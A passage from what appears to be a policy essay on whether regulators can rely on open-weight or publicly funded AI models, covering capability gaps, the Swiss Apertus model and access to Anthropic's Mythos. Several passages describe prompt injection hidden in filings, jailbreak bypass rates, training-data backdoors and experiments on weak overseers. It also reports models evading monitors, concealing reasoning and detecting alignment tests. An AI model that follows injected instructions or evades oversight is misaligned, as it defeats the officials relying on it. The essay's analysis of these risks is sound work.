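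Open-weight models lag further behind on tests that their developers haven't seen. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months before it. CAISI chose its own tests in advance, including some unpublished ones, and put the lag at about eight months. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests and estimated a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, or the answers may leak into the training data. A new safety filing is in effect a private test, so a regulator should plan for the longer lag.

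CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, show how uneven the gap is:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 78% |
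| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

On CAISI's overall scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

A gap in one field can also close quickly. In July, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%. By September, Anthropic researchers were warning in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) that another Chinese open-weight model could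 build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced its own first model with that ability only five months earlier.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A regulator that reviews a model before release is dealing with a private model, so its in-house tool will be further behind the system under review than the published lag. How much that matters depends on whether checking a system takes as much ability as building it.

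### Where the weights come from

A regulator that runs an open-weight model in-house still has no control over how it was trained. Few organisations train strong models and publish the weights, and most of them are Chinese companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, and nine are Chinese. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. A US regulator that reviews AI developers may therefore have to choose between a model from a company it oversees and one from a company in a rival country. If a Chinese model read an American developer's filing and the developer lost its case, the developer would surely raise this on appeal, even if the model's work were flawless.

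Developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data secret. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A few fully open models exist, including some from public institutions, but an oversight body has no way to check what most of the strongest open-weight models were trained on.

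Secret training data matter especially because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a common and cheap way to improve a model, and American developers have complained since early 2025 that Chinese competitors distill their models without permission. If the regulator's in-house model was trained on outputs from the developer under review, that developer has helped shape the regulator's tool, even if the two have no contract or connection. The in-house model may then have the same blind spots as the developer's model and rate the developer's work too highly, as the judge models did in Goel and colleagues' test. The regulator can't trace this influence without the training records, but it can measure how much the two models' errors overlap on its own old cases, as it would for a panel.

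The US government has tested Chinese models for political slant and for weaknesses that outsiders could exploit. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That slant could rule a model out for a newsroom covering China, but it would matter less to a banking supervisor reading loan data.

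In the same evaluation, CAISI built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. This is a risk for oversight bodies because they constantly read documents written by the parties they oversee. A developer could hide an instruction on page 300 of its filing for the overseer's AI to describe the safeguards as adequate. Cutting the server off from the internet would stop a hijacked model from sending files out, but it would not stop the model from writing a false summary.

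The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models. This raises concerns about misuse, but it may help a regulator, because a model that rarely refuses is less likely to skip the pages on dangerous capabilities.

The government that produced these results has an interest in the outcome. In the announcement, the US commerce secretary calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the president's AI plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The DeepSeek models in that evaluation are also more than a year old. Still, the tests are specific enough for another body to repeat, and NIST has since published assessments of newer Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a regulator choosing a model can build on existing work.

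Testers can measure slant that shows up in ordinary answers, but a model can also have a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Research in 2025 and 2026 showed that a developer, or an outsider who slips text into the training data, can teach a model such a behaviour. For example, a model might summarise every filing fairly except those that mention one company's name. Testing on past cases would miss this unless those cases included that company, and further training often fails to remove the behaviour. Inspecting the weights is not yet a reliable way to find it. Testers can plant cases in the installed system and look for odd results, but they have to guess the trigger.

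Closed models can carry hidden behaviour too, and their customers can't examine the weights. Thousands of people can study the same open-weight model, and a discovery by one of them helps everyone who runs it. The supplier of a hosted model could also add a bias after learning which case a regulator is reviewing. If the regulator runs a downloaded model in-house, the maker would have had to plan the bias before the download. That makes a targeted attack much harder, though a general bias in favour of the maker or its country would still work.

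### If companies stop releasing weights

Developers have no obligation to give oversight bodies the weights of their next model. Meta's Llama models dominate the early part of Lambert's timeline, but according to Epoch AI's data, Meta offered Muse Spark only as a hosted service in April 2026. Alibaba, a major Chinese publisher of open weights, did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Mozilla reports that a major American lab moved the other way, returning to open weights in the summer of 2026.

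Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It predicts that they will spread in repetitive automated work, which would fund more such models. Much of an oversight body's work is repetitive, such as sorting complaints or finding every mention of a test in a filing. But the essay also predicts that closed developers will pull ahead where they can train on user feedback, and an in-house model that sends nothing out provides no such feedback.

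A model already on the regulator's servers would keep working if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, but it would fall behind. On Epoch AI's index, the leading OpenAI model rose from 150 points in August 2025 to 158 in April 2026, about a point a month. At that pace, a regulator that starts 8 points behind and receives nothing new for a year would end up about 20 points behind, roughly the distance between GPT-4o in late 2024 and GPT-5. Training the old model further on the regulator's own files would help with familiar work but probably wouldn't close a gap of that size. The regulator can download each strong new release while the licence allows it, even with no immediate plan to use it, so that it has a recent model if releases stop.

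Governments could also stop the release of open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if such findings lead to restrictions on open ones, but the worry about misuse is real. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. If the question returns, legislators will probably ask AI regulators for advice, and a regulator that depends on open-weight models for its own work should declare that interest before advising them.

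## Publicly funded models and computing

A regulator that runs an open-weight model in-house still relies on a company, often a Chinese one, to have trained it fairly and to publish the next model. Under an approach called public AI, public or non-commercial institutions fund and govern the models and computing instead.

A publicly funded model could give an oversight body three advantages over an ordinary downloaded model. The developer sells no AI, so it has no safety filing for the regulator to review. It publishes its training data and code, so outsiders can look for the cause of a slant as well as measure it. And a public or non-profit host can run the model for bodies that can't afford their own servers.

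Few projects provide all three. A model needs computing power for training, data, people to train it and decide how it should behave, a host, and the staff and money to fix it and eventually replace it. A public institution may control one of these and depend on a company for another, so a regulator has to check each one.

### Apertus, layer by layer

Switzerland's Apertus is nearly public at every layer. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the centre contributed more than 10 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The universities' supervisory board also funded the work, and partners contributed, most notably the telecoms company Swisscom.

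The centre's supercomputer, Alps, has nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) describes training on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips at once. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the final run took 6 million chip-hours and the whole project perhaps 10 million. It estimates the cost at $36 million to $100 million, at commercial rates of $6 to $10 per chip-hour. At the $4 rate assumed earlier for rented chips, the cost would be $24 million to $40 million. No cloud company can switch Alps off, but the centre still has to buy its chips from Nvidia.

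The training text came from openly available sources. The team removed pages from sites whose owners had since opted out of AI training, which reduced the English text by about 8% and the rest by 4%. An outside rating, OSAI Index's *Apertus*, found in September 2025 that the team had published the data, the code and the weights from many stages of training. A regulator can therefore search the data for a developer's own publications, or for text that someone planted to create a hidden behaviour. However, 15 trillion tokens are too many for anyone to read, and proving that the weights came from the published data would mean repeating the final run, at a cost of about $24 million.

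Commercial models have still influenced Apertus. In some languages, the newest version occasionally names another company as its maker. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) say this plausibly comes from web pages written by other models. The Swiss developers also drafted a charter of eleven articles on how Apertus should behave. To train the first version to follow it, they asked the model about controversial issues and had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score how well the answers respected Swiss civic principles. The developers did publish this method, so a regulator can take it into account.

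An oversight body can run Apertus in-house or use a host. The main host outside Switzerland is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service with funding from Mozilla and two other organisations. It set aside 115,000 chip-hours for the launch month, enough to run about 160 chips continuously, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). Its computing partners include public institutions in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia, but Amazon Web Services is listed first. A regulator that sent a filing to this service might therefore be using the machines of a company that itself develops AI. Sanders and Schneier say the service may turn to advertising or subscriptions to sustain itself.

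Upkeep is probably the weakest layer. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, told Sanders and Schneier that much of the work of maintaining a model for civic use produces no publications and doesn't count towards tenure. The project's supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to work alongside the researchers. Commercial developers get feedback from their customers every day. Since September 2026 the Apertus team has also received feedback from users of Proton's AI assistant, Lumo, who choose to share it, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

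### What Apertus can and cannot do

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It trained the larger version on another 2 trillion tokens and added image input, experimental audio input and an optional reasoning mode, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The model can now take in 262,144 tokens at once, up from 65,536. At 500 words a page, that is about 390 pages, up from about 100. The hypothetical 600-page safety filing still wouldn't fit, so officials would have to feed it in two parts, with page 412 in the second.

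Xu and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download, with reasoning modes switched off. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion parameters) | K2-V2 (70 billion, fully open) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56 | 73 | 82 | 85 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32 | 54 | 62 | 72 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 53 | 72 | 75 | 79 |
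| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 61 | 56 | 82 | 73 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88 | 31 | 88 | 91 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 70 | 71 | 74 | 78 |

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Apertus scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus but do better on questions about Switzerland.

Some users of Apertus blame its weaker performance on its strict data rules. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, said in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that true openness rules out some data, which affects performance. The measured effect was modest when Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed datasets with unsuitable licences from one fine-tuning mix, with the average score falling from 46.6% to 43.5%. K2-V2, whose developers also publish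 their training data, does much better than Apertus on science and mathematics. A lack of computing and experience may explain more of the gap than the data rules do.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds tools on Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model's first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The leading open-weight models are only months behind.

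After its final training, the larger version of Apertus 1.5 refused 68% of a set of requests that resemble harmful ones but are mostly harmless, up from 3% at an earlier stage. The final version might therefore refuse to process parts of a safety filing. The team has published the model from each stage, so a regulator could use the earlier one, though it scores lower on most other tests. The final version also gave wrong answers 60% of the time on short factual questions when it had no documents to consult. Officials should use it only when they supply the source text, and should check what it cites.

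Liip, a Zurich digital agency, ran Apertus in a chatbot that uses the city's web pages to answer questions. In Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026), Apertus averaged 4.70 out of 6 on 20 questions, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family, averaged 5.15. Apertus scored 0.61 and Luna 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers stick to their sources. The second gap matters more to a body that has to defend its findings. Apertus was at a disadvantage, since Liip paired it with different search software and gave it half as much source text. Liip limited the text because Apertus, though trained with public money, costs about four times as much per token to use through a host.

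### Singapore and Spain

Singapore has moved towards a cheaper approach. Its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages are part of a S$70 million national programme. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, conceded that SEA-LION is not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards.

AI Singapore trained the earliest versions of SEA-LION from scratch. It later switched to commercial open-weight models, and in 2025 it built a version on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with technical support from Alibaba, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Qwen3 had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the SEA-LION version added 100 billion in the region's languages, less than 0.3% more. AI Singapore contributed regional data and tested the result. Version 4.5, from May 2026, builds on newer models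 from Alibaba and Google, and its developers also distilled stronger models into it (release announced in Montalan, 2026).

IMDA, the government agency behind the programme, presents this as an advantage. Its *National Multimodal LLM Programme* describes SEA-LION as inheriting the strengths of the models it builds on. That seems right for translation or a public information service. But SEA-LION also inherits training data that the companies keep secret, so a regulator reviewing Alibaba or Google would gain little independence by switching to one of these versions. AI Singapore now also offers a version built on Apertus. Teo told Swissinfo that AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

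Spain kept control of more layers. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA, a model that specialises in Spain's co-official languages, and released it in January 2025. The launch went badly, and Sanders and Schneier report that a more refined version, tuned to follow instructions, did not arrive until December. An oversight body that had planned its work around the first release would have lost most of a year.

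### What public computing budgets can buy

Other public schemes pay for computing and leave it to researchers to decide what to train.

| Scheme | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), United States | A federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years in 2023 | Pilot began in January 2024 with computing from agencies and companies |
| CalCompute, California | None in the 2025 law that created it | Planning; a framework is due by 1 January 2027 |
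| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | About €500 million | Opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| AI gigafactories, European Union | €20 billion fund announced in 2025 | Plan for up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each |

Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the NAIRR pilot as contributors, so an AI regulator that relied on it would be accepting computing from companies it may review. Public computing schemes also mainly serve researchers and businesses, and a regulator with an eight-week deadline can't wait for a committee to award it computing time.

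Publicly funded models are also trained with far less computation than frontier models. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The first Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 80 times as many. During Apertus's training, each chip on Alps performed about 300 trillion operations per second. At that speed, JUPITER would need more than two years for a run the size of Grok 4's, with no other users. A gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips would need a little over six months.

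Training costs are also rising. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Europe could afford one or two of those, but a single small country probably couldn't.

### Whether a public model is worth the money

Sanders and Schneier argue that many of the harms people blame on AI come from the business strategies of the companies that sell it. A public developer could respect the owners of its training data, charge users what the service costs, and answer to citizens. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argue that the government should have a public option so that it builds its own expertise and doesn't depend on a few contractors for a critical technology.

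One objection to publicly funded models is that better ones are already free to download. A regulator can keep its questions private and its model version fixed with any open-weight model, so a publicly funded one offers no advantage in either respect. A public developer also has no obligation to keep releasing new versions.

A public model does have the advantage of a known origin. If a developer loses its case and objects on appeal to the regulator's choice of AI, a regulator that used a fully open model can show the court what went into it. This advantage is narrow, and it only helps if the model is good enough for the task.

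A weaker model may still be useful for checking a stronger one. Suppose a regulator's main model gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, Apertus gets 25% wrong, and their errors are independent. The two would disagree on 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 27.5% of questions. An official who checked every disagreement would review 275 answers in every 1,000 and find about 38 of the main model's 50 errors. That is a lot of checking, but it may be worthwhile for the few dozen questions that decide a case. If the models make some of the same errors, the official would find fewer.

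A government that funds a model could also press its developers to make it less critical of the government's record. This would affect an audit office or a newsroom more than an AI regulator. Switzerland's federal auditors, for instance, examine the accounts of the universities that built Apertus. Publishing the data and every stage of training makes such interference easier to detect, provided someone examines what is published.

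### Who uses public models

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino has adapted the smaller version to translate confidential documents in its own data centre. It previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Ticino's results suggest that a weak general model can do well at one narrow job after extra training. In Artificialy's tests, the adapted version scored 94%, compared with 90% before adaptation and 91.4% for a Meta model, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026).

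The closest example to oversight work comes from Bajour, a small online news outlet in Basel. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Bajour runs Apertus in its newsroom and has built a tool for searching years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Journalists use it to trace a politician's positions over time and find contradictions between earlier statements and later actions. Even a model that makes many mistakes can be useful for this task, because a reporter can check each quotation against the transcript before publishing it, though the main risk is that the tool misses a contradiction.

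No regulator, court or audit office appears to rely on a public model for its oversight work yet. Liip, which builds chatbots for public bodies, told Swissinfo that it hadn't used Apertus in any client project because it felt the model wasn't ready.

### Protecting a public model from its funders

Apertus's licence already gives its users some protection. If the Swiss government stopped funding the project, every existing copy would keep working, and others could continue the project from the published code. But the funders control the next version, Apertus 2.0, which the team plans for 2027. The team already uses a significant share of the country's public computing for AI, which Lavrovsky admits is a matter of debate.

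An endowment would take that decision out of the annual budget. Ten million chip-hours a year at $4 each cost $40 million, and 20 staff at $200,000 each bring the total to $44 million. A fund that pays out 4% a year would need about $1.1 billion to cover that. It would sustain a project of the present size, but if the cost of frontier training keeps growing, the project's model would fall further behind frontier models.

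It is harder to settle who governs the model. The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and campaigners, called for public access, public accountability and permanent public goods in its 2024 white paper. Apertus does well on access. On accountability, Sanders and Schneier note that the project is largely independent of Swiss politics by design and that its scientists don't want to give up control. The developers consulted about 140 residents on their charter and found 97% agreement on average, which is a weak basis for claiming to represent a country. Sanders and Schneier would like the project to have the kind of political oversight that a public water or electricity company has.

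Political control of a publicly funded model could weaken an oversight body's independence, since the politicians steering the model may be the people the body investigates. A board with fixed terms would be safer, especially if several institutions appointed its members and none of them worked for an AI company. INTOSAI's principles call for secure tenure for the heads of audit offices for much the same reason. The board should also publish every change to the charter, with reasons, before training begins.

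Several countries could also own a model together, so that no single government could end the project or dictate the model's behaviour. "An Airbus for AI", a proposal on Public AI's website, would combine existing national laboratories and companies into a shared frontier developer. Joshua Tan, who works on the Inference Utility, doubts that most countries have the capacity or the interest to build a large model alone, which makes partnership attractive. But each government would have to persuade its voters to pay for a model that also serves other countries, and the partners would have to agree on how the model should handle questions on which they disagree.

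## Whether overseers need AI as strong as the AI they oversee

An oversight body can keep control of its AI by running an open-weight or publicly funded model, but that model will usually be weaker than those available to the developers it reviews. If overseers need AI as strong as the AI they oversee, these models are of little use to bodies that review AI developers, and those bodies would have to rent their tools from the companies they review. Overseers seem to need AI that strong for some of their work, but probably not for most of it.

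### Why an overseer might need equal strength

Language models have made long documents easy to produce. In the invented case, the developer could use its best model to expand the 600-page filing to 6,000 pages, answering every question the officials are likely to ask. At 20 pages an hour and 25 hours a week each, the three officials would need four of their eight weeks to read it once between them. They would need AI to get through it, and a model that loses track of long technical arguments would miss more as the filings became more complex.

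If the developer knows which open-weight model the regulator runs, it could also download that model, ask it to summarize the draft filing, and reword page 412 until the summary omits the failed safeguard. Every sentence in the filing would still be true. A strong model would be good at this rewording and could try thousands of versions overnight. Renting a frontier model wouldn't protect the regulator, because the developer can rent it too. Keeping the choice of model and the prompts confidential until the decision would probably help more.

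Firms that let AI act for them create a problem of speed for supervisors. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examined the EU's AI Act and the rules for online platforms, data protection and UK financial services. They argue that regulators assume a firm's staff understand and can control the risks of their work, and that this assumption fails when an AI agent chooses its own way of reaching a goal, or when only the agent's developer knows its weaknesses. Checking afterwards then does little to manage the risk, so they want regulation to become active instead of reactive. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the research, although the proposal to extend regulation to AI suppliers is unlikely to suit Microsoft.

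The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, raises a similar concern. In a passage that Reed and colleagues quote, it warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for a decision made through AI, and that the responsible people may lack "meaningful human control". The review recommends that the regulator use AI to supervise firms. That is a good argument for giving the FCA AI, but a weaker one for giving it AI as strong as the firms'. A system that screens a bank's transactions has to be fast, and cheap enough to run all day, and a model some months behind the frontier may do the job well.

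### What a simple checker can do

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could read that much, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

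Lean reduces a proof to basic steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether fixed rules allow each one. If any step breaks the rules, the whole proof fails. The kernel needs no information about prime numbers to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People only have to confirm that the statement being proved really is the hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. An institution with enough computing time could therefore check, without AI, a result that took a frontier model to find.

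A safety filing has no such checker. Nobody can write its main claim, that the remaining risk is acceptable, as a formula, because the claim depends on how people will use the model and how much harm a society will tolerate. Its tests also cover only the cases that somebody tried. If the safeguard on page 412 had held in all 40 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. A filing can also read well with a test missing, so omissions are harder to catch than in a proof, which fails the check if it lacks a step.

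A regulator can still use its legal powers to make parts of a filing easy to check. Suppose it orders the developer to submit a table of results with one row per trial. A few lines of code would list every failure, including the three on page 412. Inspectors with access to the original logs could check for falsification by comparing a sample of rows. If someone had altered 1% of 10,000 rows, checking 300 at random would expose at least one alteration about 95% of the time. Neither check gets harder as the developer's model gets stronger, unless somebody has also tampered with the logs.

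These powers help only if officials know what to ask for. Officials can order a test in a language they suspect the developer neglected, but not a test for a danger that none of them has thought of. A stronger model could help by suggesting such dangers, which is one reason to have one.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one. It treats oversight as a game in which the stronger model tries to get something past the overseer, and it rates the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one it loses. Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each game, and the skill gap between two models is the difference between their general ratings. A model's game rating stays flat while the model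 is too weak to play, rises with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

The researchers first tried the method on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles, and then on four games for language models. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates for the overseer:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate, in which one side defends a false answer | 51.7% |
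| Mafia, a party game about spotting liars | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, which involves a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the overseen model gets stronger. A regulator with an in-house model could realistically face a gap of this size, since GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by about as much in CAISI's tests, although those tests measured tasks solved rather than games won.

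The type of task seems to matter as much as the gap in capability, since the overseer does about five times better in Debate than in Backdoor Code. A stronger model also has no advantage on tasks that both models have mastered, and a regulator has many of these, such as finding every mention of a test or checking that percentages add up.

The estimates also allow for chains, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. If an overseer has an advantage worth 400 points, perhaps because it can see the other model's working, it succeeds half the time against a model rated 400 points higher. With one model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail. Without the initial advantage, a two-step chain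 succeeds 6% of the time, compared with 9% for direct oversight. Each extra model may also come from another supplier, so a regulator would become more dependent on suppliers for a small gain.

These games are harder on the overseer than most regulation is. The stronger model is always trying to deceive, and the overseer can't demand documents, question witnesses or impose a fine. But every game has a definite result, unlike a safety filing.

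Some earlier evidence suggests that weaker overseers can judge stronger AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two strong models argue for opposing answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the text, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it. Weaker models acting as judges got 76% of the answers right and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Courts rely on something similar, since a judge rarely knows as much engineering as the expert witnesses. A regulator could do the same by asking a critic of the developer to respond to the developer's filing, provided that the critic can afford good tools and see the evidence.

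More recent research is less encouraging for bodies that oversee AI systems themselves. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. Their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. Overseers have relied heavily on a model's visible reasoning, the working it writes out before answering. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

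In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

This weakens the argument that full access makes up for weaker AI. Written reasoning was easy to use as evidence because an official or a modest model could read it. If models do more of their reasoning internally, an overseer with full access will need better methods to interpret what it sees, and the institute says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. The problem affects an AI regulator much more than an audit office checking invoices.

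### The overseers that waited for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it excelled at finding weaknesses in software. It gave only about 50 organisations access, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. That month, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, the Bank of Canada held a similar meeting and the Bank of England planned one.

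CNBC reported in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) that the Fed went at least three months without access to Mythos, the model it was warning about. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, told the Senate on 15 July that the Fed was still asking for access to Mythos and other new models. "We are not the deciders as to who has access", he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had since gained access.

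| Organisation | Role | Access to a Mythos model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Bank | Among the first users, in April |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | US bank supervisor | Trial under way in May |
| Federal Reserve | Central bank and bank supervisor | None by 15 July |
| ENISA | EU cybersecurity agency | Offer reported on 1 June, testing confirmed on 10 September |

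In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Fed and the OCC had paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). Unnamed sources said that the regulators wanted to give the banks time to strengthen their systems, that examiners were still in contact with the banks, and that a delay did not mean less oversight. JPMorgan's chief executive said the bank had, "I think, hundreds of people" on the work full time.

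The Fed was badly placed to judge how much time banks needed to repair known flaws before it examined them. It could ask what Mythos had found in their systems, but it couldn't run the model to see what they had missed. Giving banks time for repairs may well be sensible, and the report doesn't attribute the pause to the Fed's lack of access. Still, the Fed would have learned about the danger mainly from the firms it supervises, which comes close to the information capture that Von Knebel describes. The OCC could at least share what it learned from its own trial. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, said that banks of all sizes had also raised concerns about access, according to GARP, an association of risk managers.

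A weaker model would have been a poor substitute, because its failure to find flaws in a bank's software is little evidence of what a stronger one would find. The open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues warned about in September came too late for supervisors who had to advise banks in April.

ENISA's case also involved a foreign government. The European Commission had negotiated with Anthropic for months, and officials travelled to San Francisco in late May, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. In Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access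 to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, recounts that press reports attributed the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, concern about unauthorised Chinese access and fears about cybersecurity. More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, writing in a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*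 that the ban had taken "the best models away from defenders".

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview while ENISA was shut out. ENISA had been offered the model but had never started using it, so the order didn't interrupt any of its work.

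In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations first, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September, three months after selected partners had received the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The controls therefore explain less than three weeks of ENISA's wait, which lasted more than ten weeks after they ended. ENISA still had strong AI in the meantime, because OpenAI had already given it access to its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

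### What METR saw, and what readers could not

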